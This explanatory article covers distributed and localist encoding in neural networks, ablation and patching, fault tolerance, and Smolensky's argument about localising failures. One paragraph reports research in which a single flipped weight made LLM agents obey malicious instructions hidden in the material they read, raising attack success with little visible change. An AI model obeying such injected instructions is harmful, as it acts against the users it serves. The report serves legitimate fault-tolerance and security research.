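# Distributed and Localist Encoding in Neural Networks, and Whether a Failure Can Be Traced to a Single State

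## How a neural network stores what it learns

An artificial neural network, which cognitive scientists also call a connectionist network, is a computing system in which many simple elements pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. A large network has billions of these connections. Training adjusts their strengths until the network's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. The network stores what it has learned in these strengths, rather than in rules or a list of facts that someone programmed into it.

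Researchers disagree about where a neural network stores any one piece of knowledge. On one view, a single element can stand for a single thing, such as a word or a face. On another, each item is spread across many elements, and each element helps represent many items. A more recent view places meanings in fixed patterns across many elements rather than in single ones. The disagreement matters in practice because people who build networks want to know which part caused a wrong answer. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky concluded that they generally cannot find this out in networks that spread each item across many elements, because no particular state is the one that failed.

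As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of neuron-like elements can carry out logical calculations. Interest grew until 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with no intermediate elements between input and output cannot compute some very simple functions. They also doubted that anyone could train networks with intermediate elements. Funding largely stopped, and the field revived only in 1986, with a method that could train such networks.

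### One unit, and a network of four

Each element is a *unit*, which many authors call a neuron. It holds one number, its *activation*. To compute that number, the unit takes the activation of every unit that feeds it, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, and then adds a constant of its own, the *bias*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the standard form, which for a unit with n incoming connections comes to:

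x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b

y = f(x)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, b is the bias and y is the unit's own activation. The function f is nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. The simplest choice is a step function, where y is 1 if x is above zero and 0 otherwise. Another choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

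The units in a neural network usually form *layers*. Input units receive the problem, output units give the answer, and any units in between are *hidden units*. Training specifies the correct output for each example, but not what each hidden unit should represent.

A classic example of a function that a network without hidden units cannot compute is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, show a solution with a single hidden unit. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and the output unit with weights of 1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit has a bias of −1.5 and the output unit a bias of −0.5. With step functions, the four possible inputs give the following results.

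| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden activation | Sum at output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the two inputs add 2 to the output unit, the hidden unit subtracts 2, and the bias of −0.5 brings the total to −0.5. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its only function is to keep the output unit off in that case.

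This network has five weights and two biases. These seven numbers are its *parameters*, and they don't change after training. Its *state* is the set of activations at one moment, here four numbers, and it changes with every input. Hinton places a network's long-term knowledge in its connections and weights, and its short-term knowledge in the states of its units. People can easily miss this distinction when they ask where a failure lies. A wrong answer comes from a particular state, but the input and the parameters together produced that state.

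### Training by backpropagation

A person can set seven parameters by hand. For larger networks, the method that revived the field is *backpropagation*, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* for networks with any number of hidden layers. It starts from small random weights and measures how wrong the outputs are. Their measure is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired activation across the output units. Calculus then gives the slope of that error for each weight and bias, which is how fast the error would rise if that one number rose.

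As an example of the arithmetic, suppose the exclusive-or network keeps the same seven parameters but its units use the logistic function, and both inputs are 1. (The step function can't be used for training because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite.) On the *forward pass*, the hidden unit's sum is 0.5, which gives it an activation of 0.62. The output unit's sum is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.62 − 0.5, or about 0.26, which gives an activation of 0.56 instead of the correct value, 0.

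The *backward pass* begins at the output. The error is 0.56 and the logistic function has a slope there of 0.56 × (1 − 0.56), so the error rises by about 0.139 per unit of extra input to the output unit. That is also the slope for the output bias. For each weight into the output unit, the procedure multiplies 0.139 by the activation of the sending unit, which gives 0.139 for each of the two direct weights from the inputs and 0.086 for the weight from the hidden unit. For the layer before, it multiplies 0.139 by the connecting weight of −2 and by the hidden unit's own slope, which gives −0.065 for the hidden unit's bias and for both weights that feed it. In deeper networks, the procedure repeats this multiplication for each additional layer.

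Training then adjusts every parameter slightly, in the direction opposite to its slope. The size of the adjustment is the slope times a constant called the learning rate. With a rate of 1, a single step changes all seven parameters and lowers the output from 0.56 to 0.42. Training repeats this over many examples, many times. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with only two hidden units to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six inputs, and training still took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible input patterns.

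A slope measures the effect of a tiny change in one parameter while all the others stay fixed, so it does not show which parameter caused the mistake. In the example, all seven slopes differ from zero, so all seven parameters have some influence on the error, and quite different repairs would remove it. Lowering the output bias from −0.5 to −3 brings the answer down to about 0.1. Leaving the bias alone and changing the hidden unit's weight on the output from −2 to −6 does the same. Nothing in the mistake itself favours one repair over the other. Both also worsen the answer for the inputs 1 and 0, which should be 1. The original output of 0.44 falls to 0.06 after the first repair and 0.15 after the second.

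A bigger slope also doesn't mean a bigger share of the fault. Rumelhart and colleagues note that the logistic function is steepest when a unit is at 0.5 and nearly flat when it is close to 0 or 1, so weights change most for units not yet committed to being on or off. They thought this helped keep learning stable. As a result, an output unit at 0.99 that should be at 0 gets a slope of about 0.01, a fourteenth of the one in the example, although its error is much larger. A weight from an inactive unit gets a slope of exactly zero, even if the error occurred because that unit should have been active.

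The weights a network learns depend on its starting weights. Hinton observes that networks with a few spare units typically have a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions, which is one reason training seldom gets stuck in a bad one. So two networks can produce the same outputs but divide the work among their hidden units differently.

### Localist and distributed encoding

The usual terms for describing what hidden units come to represent are from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. In a *localist* encoding ("local" in the chapter), the network has one unit for each entity. In a *distributed* encoding, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

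*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by an interpretability researcher, uses coloured shapes as an example, borrowed from the neuroscientist Thorpe. Here are four coloured shapes in each kind of code, with four units available to each.

| Item | Localist: units A B C D | Distributed: units E F G H |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 |
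| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 |
| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 |

Removing unit A leaves the localist network unable to signal a red circle but affects nothing else. Removing unit E from the distributed network takes away half the pattern for both red items and leaves both blue items intact. Sharing units has another drawback. A red circle and a blue square shown together activate all four units, as do a red square and a blue circle, so the distributed code cannot distinguish the two scenes. The localist code can, because it uses a separate unit for each item.

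Units E to H each have their own meaning (red, blue, circle and square), so the second code is distributed with respect to coloured shapes and localist with respect to colours. Hinton blames much confusion in the field on people missing this. He writes that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between the terms of some language and the units of a network, and that one can always invent a language in which the same network is localist. His lecture slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, compare calling something distributed to calling an object "moving", since both descriptions are relative to something else.

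The same layer can encode one thing in a distributed way and another in a single unit, as a network trained by Rumelhart and colleagues shows. They gave it two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to produce the right relative. Each person had their own input unit, so the input encoding was purely localist and contained no information about which people were alike. The input then passed through six hidden units, too few to give each person one. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network got the other four right. In the hidden layer, each person was now represented by a pattern over the six units, so the encoding of individuals was distributed. But single units encoded some of the features people shared: one separated English from Italian,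 another represented the generation, and another the branch of the family.

The definition also allows a system to have specialised modules. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their claim that it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where a memory lies applies to single items within a module, so someone could still trace a failure to the module.

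### Extended, or stored in the same place?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder noticed that researchers who all spoke of distributed representation often meant different things by it. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* goes through the senses he separated in a 1991 paper. In the weakest one, an item is *extended*: it takes up many units where a localist scheme would use one. Another is *coarse coding*, in which many units each respond to a broad range of inputs, the ranges overlap, and the combination pins down the exact value. Van Gelder wanted something stronger than either. In his thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he had already located the essence of the matter in *superposition*, which for him meant many contents sharing the same space. (Interpretability researchers now use the word more narrowly, for a network that stores more features than it has units.)

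A network can be distributed in one of the two main senses without the other, and the difference matters greatly for tracing failures. Imagine a network that devotes a hundred units to each fact and never uses any of them for another fact. Every fact is extended, and the network will still work after losing a few units. Yet if it gets one fact wrong, investigators can examine a definite group of a hundred units. They lose that separate group only when facts share units or weights. Sharing also comes in degrees, as LibreTexts notes, since some resources may serve many items and others only a few.

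The linear associator, the simplest memory that Hinton discusses, shows most clearly that memories can share weights and still be recalled exactly. Its input units connect directly to its output units, with no bias and no nonlinear function. Storing a pair adds to each weight the product of the activations at its two ends. In a network with two inputs and one output, storing the input pattern (0.6, 0.8) with the output 5 contributes 3 and 4 to the weights. Storing (0.8, −0.6) with the output 10 contributes 8 and −6, so the combined weights are 11 and −2. The first pattern then yields 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5, and the second yields 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10. Both outputs are exact, even though each weight is the sum of contributions from both pairs.

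Setting the first weight to zero ruins both memories. But subtracting 8 from the first weight and −6 from the second erases the second memory and leaves the first intact. Items can therefore share every weight they use and still be separable, given the right change to all the weights together. This depends on the two input patterns being orthogonal (at right angles), so that neither activates the other's output. When patterns overlap, Hinton explains, the simple method no longer gives the best result, and storing one new pair means going back over the whole set many times. Real networks have overlapping patterns and nonlinear units, so only experiments can show how nearly separable their contents are.

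### The same terms in a language model

A large language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The dominant design is the *transformer*, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out its parts in a survey of methods for finding and changing them. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is a running vector that passes through all the layers, and its usual name is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, in most models only earlier ones. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result:

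new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

People call the hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward blocks its neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of the running vector's entries and puts it through a nonlinear function, much as in the formula for a single unit, then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the vector in proportion to its activation. Many recent models have a second set of weights that gates this step. The running vector is the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added to it, so researchers can split a model's final prediction into the contributions of separate parts. The vector's individual entries do not correspond to neurons. The parameters are the weights in all these blocks, and the state at any moment consists of the running vectors and the activations inside the blocks.

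### Ablation, patching and probing

Researchers have three basic ways to find out what a part of a network does. In *ablation*, they remove the part's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and record how the output changes. In *patching*, they replace the part's activation with its value from a run on a different input, and record whether the output changes accordingly. In *probing*, they train a simple classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations, without changing the network.

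All three methods work on the exclusive-or network with its step functions. Setting the hidden unit to zero makes the network give 1 instead of 0 for the inputs 1 and 1, but leaves the other three answers right. Patching in the hidden activation from a run on 1 and 0 has the same effect. A probe on the hidden unit would easily learn to tell whether both inputs are on. But so would a probe on the two input units, by adding them up, even though the network has not computed anything at that stage. Probing finds information that is present, whether or not the network uses it. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of attention in language models, makes the same distinction between patching, which shows causal importance, and probing, which shows only what information is accessible.

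The effect of switching off a unit can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Some researchers use zero, while others prefer the unit's average activation. For the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network, the average over the four inputs is 0.25. When the unit is fixed at that value, the output unit just fails to come on for 1 and 0 and for 0 and 1, so the network gets three answers wrong, compared with one when the hidden unit is set to zero. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value and the way the output is measured among several choices that affect the results of such experiments and that researchers often leave implicit.

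A full search by patching also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate run of the model for every part. A common shortcut uses the slopes from backpropagation to estimate what each patch would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for finding candidates, which researchers should then check with real patches. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, so the estimate can be wrong when a patch makes a large one. In the step-function network, for example, the slope at the hidden unit is zero, but removing the unit flips an answer.

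*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in this field, describes the assumptions behind each method. Researchers who use patching assume that the new activation does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. Those who use probes to pick out units, and then ablate them, assume that the information is stored in individual neurons or small groups of dimensions, which may be false if the encoding is distributed.

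## The case for spreading knowledge over many units

Hinton and colleagues concede at the start of their 1986 chapter that a network with one unit per item is easier to build and understand. But they argue that a network in which items share units uses the hardware more efficiently and does several useful things without extra mechanisms. They present sharing units as one way to implement rules or diagrams of linked concepts on a network of simple units, not as a rival to them.

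### Recall, generalisation and new concepts

People can recall an item from a description of it. Asked for an intelligent actor who is also a politician, many will think of someone, even if part of the description is wrong. A conventional computer stores each item at an address and needs that address to fetch it. If it has only a description, it must search, and possible errors in the description make the search much harder because one failed match no longer rules an item out.

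In a distributed memory, a description of an item activates part of a pattern, and the connections between units fill in the rest. Hinton and colleagues treat each active unit as a small feature of the item and each connection as a weak inference from one feature to another. The network settles on a pattern that violates these inferences less than any neighbouring pattern would. A wrong detail in the description violates some of the inferences, but the other details can outweigh it.

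Several stored items can combine to make a new pattern stable, and the network will then produce that pattern just as it produces a real memory. Human memory may also lack a clear distinction between real and false memories. False memories complicate tracing errors, because they can arise in a network with no broken part.

Training stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes all help the new pattern, so their effects on it add up. On unrelated patterns, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel. They don't cancel on similar patterns, which is why the network generalises. In the chapter's example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also predicts that gorillas like them.

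Suppose that in a toy network each ape activates three units, two shared by all apes and one of its own, and that these connect to a unit for "likes onions" through weights that start at 0. Training spreads each correction equally over the active units. Learning that chimpanzees like onions raises three weights to 1/3, which gives an output of 1 for chimpanzees and 0.67 for gorillas. Suppose the network then learns that gibbons do not like onions. Their output is also 0.67, so training subtracts 0.22 from each of their three weights. This lowers the output to 0.22 for gorillas and 0.56 for chimpanzees, so the network has to relearn the first fact. If training keeps alternating between the two facts, the outputs for chimpanzees and gibbons become correct, and the one for gorillas settles at 0.4. Most of the output for chimpanzees then comes from their own unit.

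In a localist network, the same lesson would change the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. Designers can add generalisation by letting activation spread from a unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues admit that such a system is then hard to distinguish from a distributed one, because many units are active in both.

If chimpanzees and onions are alternative patterns over the same units, the network cannot easily represent both at once, a limit that defenders of localist codes stress. The paper's remedy is to use a separate group of units for each role, one for whoever does the liking and another for whatever they like. Each role then has a definite place, but its occupant is still a distributed pattern, which is why the paper describes the encoding as local at a global scale.

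Localist schemes also have trouble adding new concepts, because each one needs a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that a given unit connects to six particular units is (1/100)⁶, so the chance that any of the million does is about one in a million. Some localist designs avoid this problem with chains of intermediate units, but they use several units for every link. A distributed network can make a new pattern stable by adjusting existing weights, and it can gradually split one concept into two. It still has to find a good pattern, because a random one would need large weight changes that would damage what the network has already learned.

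### Coarse coding

The chapter shows, surprisingly, that units with vague meanings can encode a quantity more accurately than units with precise ones. Suppose a network of on-off units must encode the position of a dot in a square. A localist network gives each unit its own small zone. With 100 units, the zones form a 10 by 10 grid, so a dot moving straight across the square passes through ten codes. For a quantity with k dimensions, the accuracy of this scheme grows only as the kth root of the number of units.

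Now give each unit a larger circular zone of radius r, scatter the zones at random and let them overlap. The code for a position is the set of units whose zones contain it, and it changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. A straight path across the square enters every zone whose centre lies within r of it. Those centres occupy a strip of width 2r and length 1, which holds about 2rn of the n centres. The dot crosses each of these zones' edges twice, so the code changes about 4rn times. With 100 units and a radius of 0.1, that makes 40 changes, against ten codes for the grid. A radius of 0.2 makes 80. (These figures ignore what happens at the borders of the square.)

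In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder. Its length stays fixed, while its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions and so grows as r to the power k − 1. The accuracy a is therefore proportional to

n × r^(k−1)

Short edges in three-dimensional space, for example, take six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius of each unit's zone multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Each unit then responds to a wider range of edges, but the combination of active units identifies an edge much more precisely. For a quantity with only one dimension, the exponent is zero, so wider zones don't improve accuracy.

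Coarse coding has two limits. First, if several features fall inside the same zones, the active units no longer indicate which combination is present. A rough rule is that zones should be about as wide as the distance between features that occur together. Second, the next layer adds up the effects of the active units, and neighbouring features activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effects. Coarse coding is therefore useful only if the effect a feature should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have.

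Many tasks do not meet that condition. The chapter describes a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Neither of the first two letters alone shows whether a string is a word, so weights from single-letter units cannot separate words from non-words, much as weights from single inputs cannot compute exclusive-or. Units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solve the problem. These units would still not form a localist code in a larger vocabulary, where many words would share a pair. A distributed code therefore has to include the combinations that matter to the task, and a person or a training method has to find them.

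The derivation also assumes that every unit responds reliably. Later theorists allowed for noise by using Fisher information, which measures how precisely a quantity can be estimated from noisy responses. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that the effect of broader tuning depends on the number of dimensions. According to *The Influence of Mexican Hat Recurrent Connectivity on Noise Correlations*, they found that sharper tuning loses information above two dimensions, provided the neurons fire independently. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, considered quantities with a limited range. They found that narrow tuning was better in one and two dimensions, and that there was an optimal width in three or more.

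For a dot in a plane, the 1986 formula, which measures the number of distinct codes, favours wide zones, while the analysis by Brown and Bäcker, which measures precision under noise, favours narrow ones. In the later work, broad tuning still has a limited advantage in higher dimensions. Some recordings fit the low-dimensional case. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports that in larger groups of cells, those narrowly tuned to orientation, a one-dimensional quantity, contributed more information than broadly tuned ones.

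### From a word to its meaning

The spelling of a short word gives almost no information about its meaning. Mapping spellings to meanings should therefore suit localist encoding, because a distributed network tends to give similar spellings similar meanings. Hinton and colleagues chose the task for that reason.

Their network has a bottom layer of letter units, a middle layer, and a top layer of meaning units, each of which stands for one feature of meaning. Each middle unit responds to a set of words, such as those that begin with certain letters, and supports every feature of meaning found in any of those words. A meaning unit switches on only if all the active middle units support it. The input word's features always switch on, because the word belongs to every active unit's set. Any other feature switches on only if each of those sets happens to include a word with that feature.

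Three numbers determine how often that happens. Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning includes a given feature, w the number of words in each middle unit's set, and u the number of middle units that a word activates. Take a feature that the word's meaning lacks. A middle unit fails to support it only if the other w − 1 words in the set lack it too, which has probability (1 − p)^(w−1). The probability f that all u active units support the wrong feature is therefore

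f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

If w is 1, each middle unit serves a single word, so the code is localist and f is zero. With u = w = 5, f is about 0.071 when p is 0.2 and 0.0048 when p is 0.1. An f of 0.071 is too high, because a word that lacks 24 features would pick up one or two false ones on average.

Sharing is much safer when features are rarer. With p = 0.01, u = 100 and w = 200, the network has twice as many words as middle units, and f is only about 5 in ten million. So sharing can save units even when the pairings are arbitrary. But the saving ends abruptly as words are added, because f jumps to 0.16 if w rises to 400.

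### Damage and relearning

The formula leaves out fine-tuning of individual weights and connections among the meaning units, both of which should help a real network. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained a small network that included them, with 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units. Each unit switched on and off with probabilities that depended on its input. The network learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings. Each feature had a 0.2 chance of belonging to each word. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

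They then removed single middle units. This typically raised the error rate slightly for several words without eliminating any word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times. A localist network could also have handled this task with 20 middle units, one per word. With one unit missing, it would have failed every test of that unit's word, or about 500 in 10,000 if the tests covered the words evenly. A researcher could also have identified the missing unit from those errors.

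In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. The connections among the meaning units tend to pull a slightly wrong pattern towards the nearest familiar one. This usually corrects the pattern but sometimes turns it into the meaning of a different word, and the output then shows no sign of damage. Hinton and colleagues compare these errors to deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

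In a second experiment they added noise to every connection to or from a middle unit. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was below 99.9% because they had made the network respond faster.) Retraining then raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. The network also improved on a few words they had left out of the retraining, although the meanings of those words were unrelated to those of the others.

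This happens because every weight helps to encode every word. Retraining on some of the words tends to remove the noise from all the weights, so the network also improves on the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not improve on the other words this way, so the effect is regarded as a sign of distributed encoding. Experimenters can test for it without knowing what any unit represents.

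### How much damage a network can take

Engineers took up the idea that such networks might run on unreliable hardware. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. *Fault tolerance* means that a system still works properly after a fault, while *graceful degradation* means only that its performance declines gradually. The 1986 network degraded gracefully, but whether it was fault tolerant depends on how many errors a user will accept.

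El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, in *When Neurons Fail* (2017), worked out how many losses a network with one hidden layer is certain to survive without retraining. Suppose its output is within ε′ of the correct value and the user can accept an error of ε. No activation exceeds 1, so a unit that goes silent changes the output by at most the size of its outgoing weight. If the largest such weight is w_m, the network can lose any N hidden units as long as

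N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m

If the user tolerates an error of ε = 0.10, the intact network's error is ε′ = 0.02, and no weight is above 0.01, the network can lose any eight units. If one weight is 0.1, the formula no longer guarantees that it can lose even one. On this analysis, spreading the work protects a network when every unit contributes little and the network is more accurate than the user needs. A network with the minimum number of units for its task has no margin for losing any. In deeper networks, later layers can also amplify the error.

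The formula covers the worst case, in which the units with the largest weights fail while fully active. Accidental failures usually do less damage. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) derived a separate bound for the loss of a small random subset of units, for networks in which neighbouring units behave alike.

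Experiments on small networks have had mixed results. Kulakov and colleagues disabled random units in a 2,000-unit network that had learned 20 pairs of patterns. The probability of a correct output was 90% with 2% of the units disabled, 60% with 5% disabled, and 50% with 10% disabled. They call the decline graceful "in some sense" and conclude that designers have to build in fault tolerance.

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, was more sceptical. He trained networks to sort patterns into six classes and then introduced faults. An error in one weight had little effect, but one faulty unit could easily cause substantial misclassification, even in networks with spare units. His results may differ from the 1986 result partly because his faulty units sent wrong values, whereas Hinton and colleagues removed theirs. Piuri also notes that with distributed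 encoding, an error in one unit affects the whole computation, so engineers cannot confine it in the usual way.

Retraining helped his networks only partly, and he shows why. Suppose a layer has H units and one fails. For each unit in the next layer, the other H − 1 weights must make up for the lost input on each of the P training patterns. This gives P equations with H − 1 unknowns, which usually have no exact solution if there are many more patterns than units. Later layers may still compensate for some of the remaining error.

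In large language models, the damage depends heavily on which units fail. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models and measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, setting up to 1,000 random neurons to zero raised perplexity gradually. But all 21 models also had a small critical set of neurons, in some cases as few as three, and collapsed when the whole set was removed. In Llama-3.2-1B, the set has four neurons.

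| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Removing these neurons together reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks in the three largest models tested. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. They are not localist units for particular facts either. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes the same kind of collapse in a model that handles both images and text. Removing as few as four neurons from its language part led to repetitive or empty output, whereas removing neurons from its vision part only impaired its understanding of images.

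Most of the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found lie at the step where a feed-forward block compresses its result back to the width of the running vector. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single random bits in the weights or activations of three language models. The flips lowered average accuracy by at most about five percentage points on any of 13 tasks. The early and middle layers largely corrected the errors, but the last three or four did not. Within the final layer, the same compression step was the most fragile, which suggests that the risk of failure is concentrated in certain places even if the models' knowledge is widely spread.

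Averages can also hide the effect of a single fault. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one weight of models that work as agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%. In a test with several steps, the agents sometimes corrected a malformed command, but none recovered when a fault made the model repeat a single token until it reached its limit.

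One fault, a change to a single weight, had led an agent to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Rubey and colleagues then ran the same altered model on the whole test set. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault, while the agent's success at its proper tasks barely changed, from 56% to 58%. On tasks that involved the messaging service Slack, the attacks' success rate rose from 57% to 92%. The researchers knew which weight was responsible because they had changed it themselves, but someone who saw only the agent's behaviour would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

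## The argument that no single state is to blame

A network in which nothing has broken can still give wrong answers. Smolensky argued that even someone who could read every activation in such a network might find no single state that had failed.

### Smolensky's claim

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed that a cognitive system differs from other complicated physical systems, such as rivers, in keeping a large number of goal conditions met in a wide variety of environments. A "goal" here is a condition that the system tends to maintain, with no intention implied. A river reliably meets only one, that it flows downhill. A cockroach keeps up its intake of food and oxygen, and limits its chances of being crushed, almost anywhere. The most important goal for Smolensky's purposes was prediction, which means correctly inferring the rest of a situation from partial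 information about it.

Smolensky then proposed that a system's internal states are "veridical", or true, representations of its environment to the extent that the system meets its goals. If the goal is prediction, a state is accurate to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. On this account, nobody can find a state false by examining it alone, because it produces a prediction only through the rest of the network. Every state belongs to a large causal system, he writes, and failures to meet goals "cannot in general be localized to any particular state or state component".

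In technical writing, "in general" usually means that something is not guaranteed, so the claim allows exceptions. One error cannot settle it, whether or not that error can be traced to a single unit. In the sentence just before, Smolensky writes without this qualification that, on his account of accuracy, it is not possible to localise a failure of representation. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, quote that sentence as "not necessarily possible", which is milder than his published wording.

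The unqualified sentence depends on Smolensky's account of accuracy and has little to do with distributed encoding. If a localist network's unit for "dog" came on for a cat, most people would say that the unit was wrong. On Smolensky's account, accuracy would still depend on how well the whole system does, so the localist network would be no easier to diagnose. Readers who reject the account have no reason to accept the sentence, but they can still accept the version with "in general" as a claim about causes, which experiments can test. On that reading, many states contribute to each output, so a wrong output need not result from a single state.

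Smolensky compares the problem to finding the mistake in a scientific theory. A theory's predictions depend on many assumptions at once, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers blamed an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they blamed another unseen planet, but this time Newton's theory of gravity was wrong. In both cases, later evidence identified the faulty assumption. The comparison supports the view that an error alone does not identify its source, but gives much less support to the view that nobody can find the source by other means.

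People who set a network's weights by hand run into the same difficulty, which Smolensky calls the "assignment of blame" problem, after Minsky. He counts its solution among the central achievements of learning procedures such as backpropagation, although they solve it only in a limited sense. He notes that a trainer can give a network the right answer but cannot tell it which rule it broke, so the network must assign blame "in an undirected way". Smolensky thought networks might need much less training if someone could focus the blame by citing the broken rule.

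Smolensky accepts that distributed states have meaningful parts. Following a suggestion by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, he subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. In his imaginary network, this leaves features such as hot liquid, a burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a different set. The network therefore has something like a part for coffee, but its boundaries are rough and the features in it change with the context. Anyone tracing several mistakes about coffee to their source might have to look for a somewhat different pattern each time.

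### What it means to localise a failure

Localising a failure means naming a part of the network as its location. People who say they have done this can mean at least three different things.

Investigators who trace a failure to a single state may have found a damaged part, one that no longer works as it did or as its builders intended. Examples are the unit that Hinton and colleagues removed from their word network and the weight in which Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits. Investigators need a healthy version of a part to compare it with before they can call it damaged. Distributed encoding can make damage very hard to infer from behaviour, but the damage still has a definite location.

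Investigators may instead have found a state that misrepresents the world, such as the "dog" unit that comes on for a cat. This can happen without any damage. But a state can misrepresent something only if it has a meaning of its own, one that investigators can establish without knowing whether the whole network succeeded. Smolensky's account of accuracy rules out this kind of meaning.

Investigators who trace a failure to one part of a network may have found a part they can change to correct the error without affecting other behaviour. To make this claim, they have to decide which other behaviour must stay the same and how large a part may be. If the entire network counts as a part, they can always localise the failure, but they learn nothing by doing so.

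A failure can be localised in one of these ways and not in another. For example, if a weight into a unit has lost half its strength, raising the unit's bias may compensate for the loss on every input that matters. Changing only the bias then repairs the failure, even though the damage was to the weight.

### A worked example

Suppose an output unit receives signals from two hidden units and simply adds them up, with no nonlinear function:

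y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b

The weights are w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, and the bias b is 0. For one input, the hidden activations h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0.5, which gives an output of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The correct output is 1, so the network's output is wrong even though nothing in the network is damaged.

Raising h₁ to 4 would correct the output, since 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and so would raising h₂ to 2, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. An investigator could therefore blame either state. Smaller increases in both, h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 1.5, would also correct the output. The error itself gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

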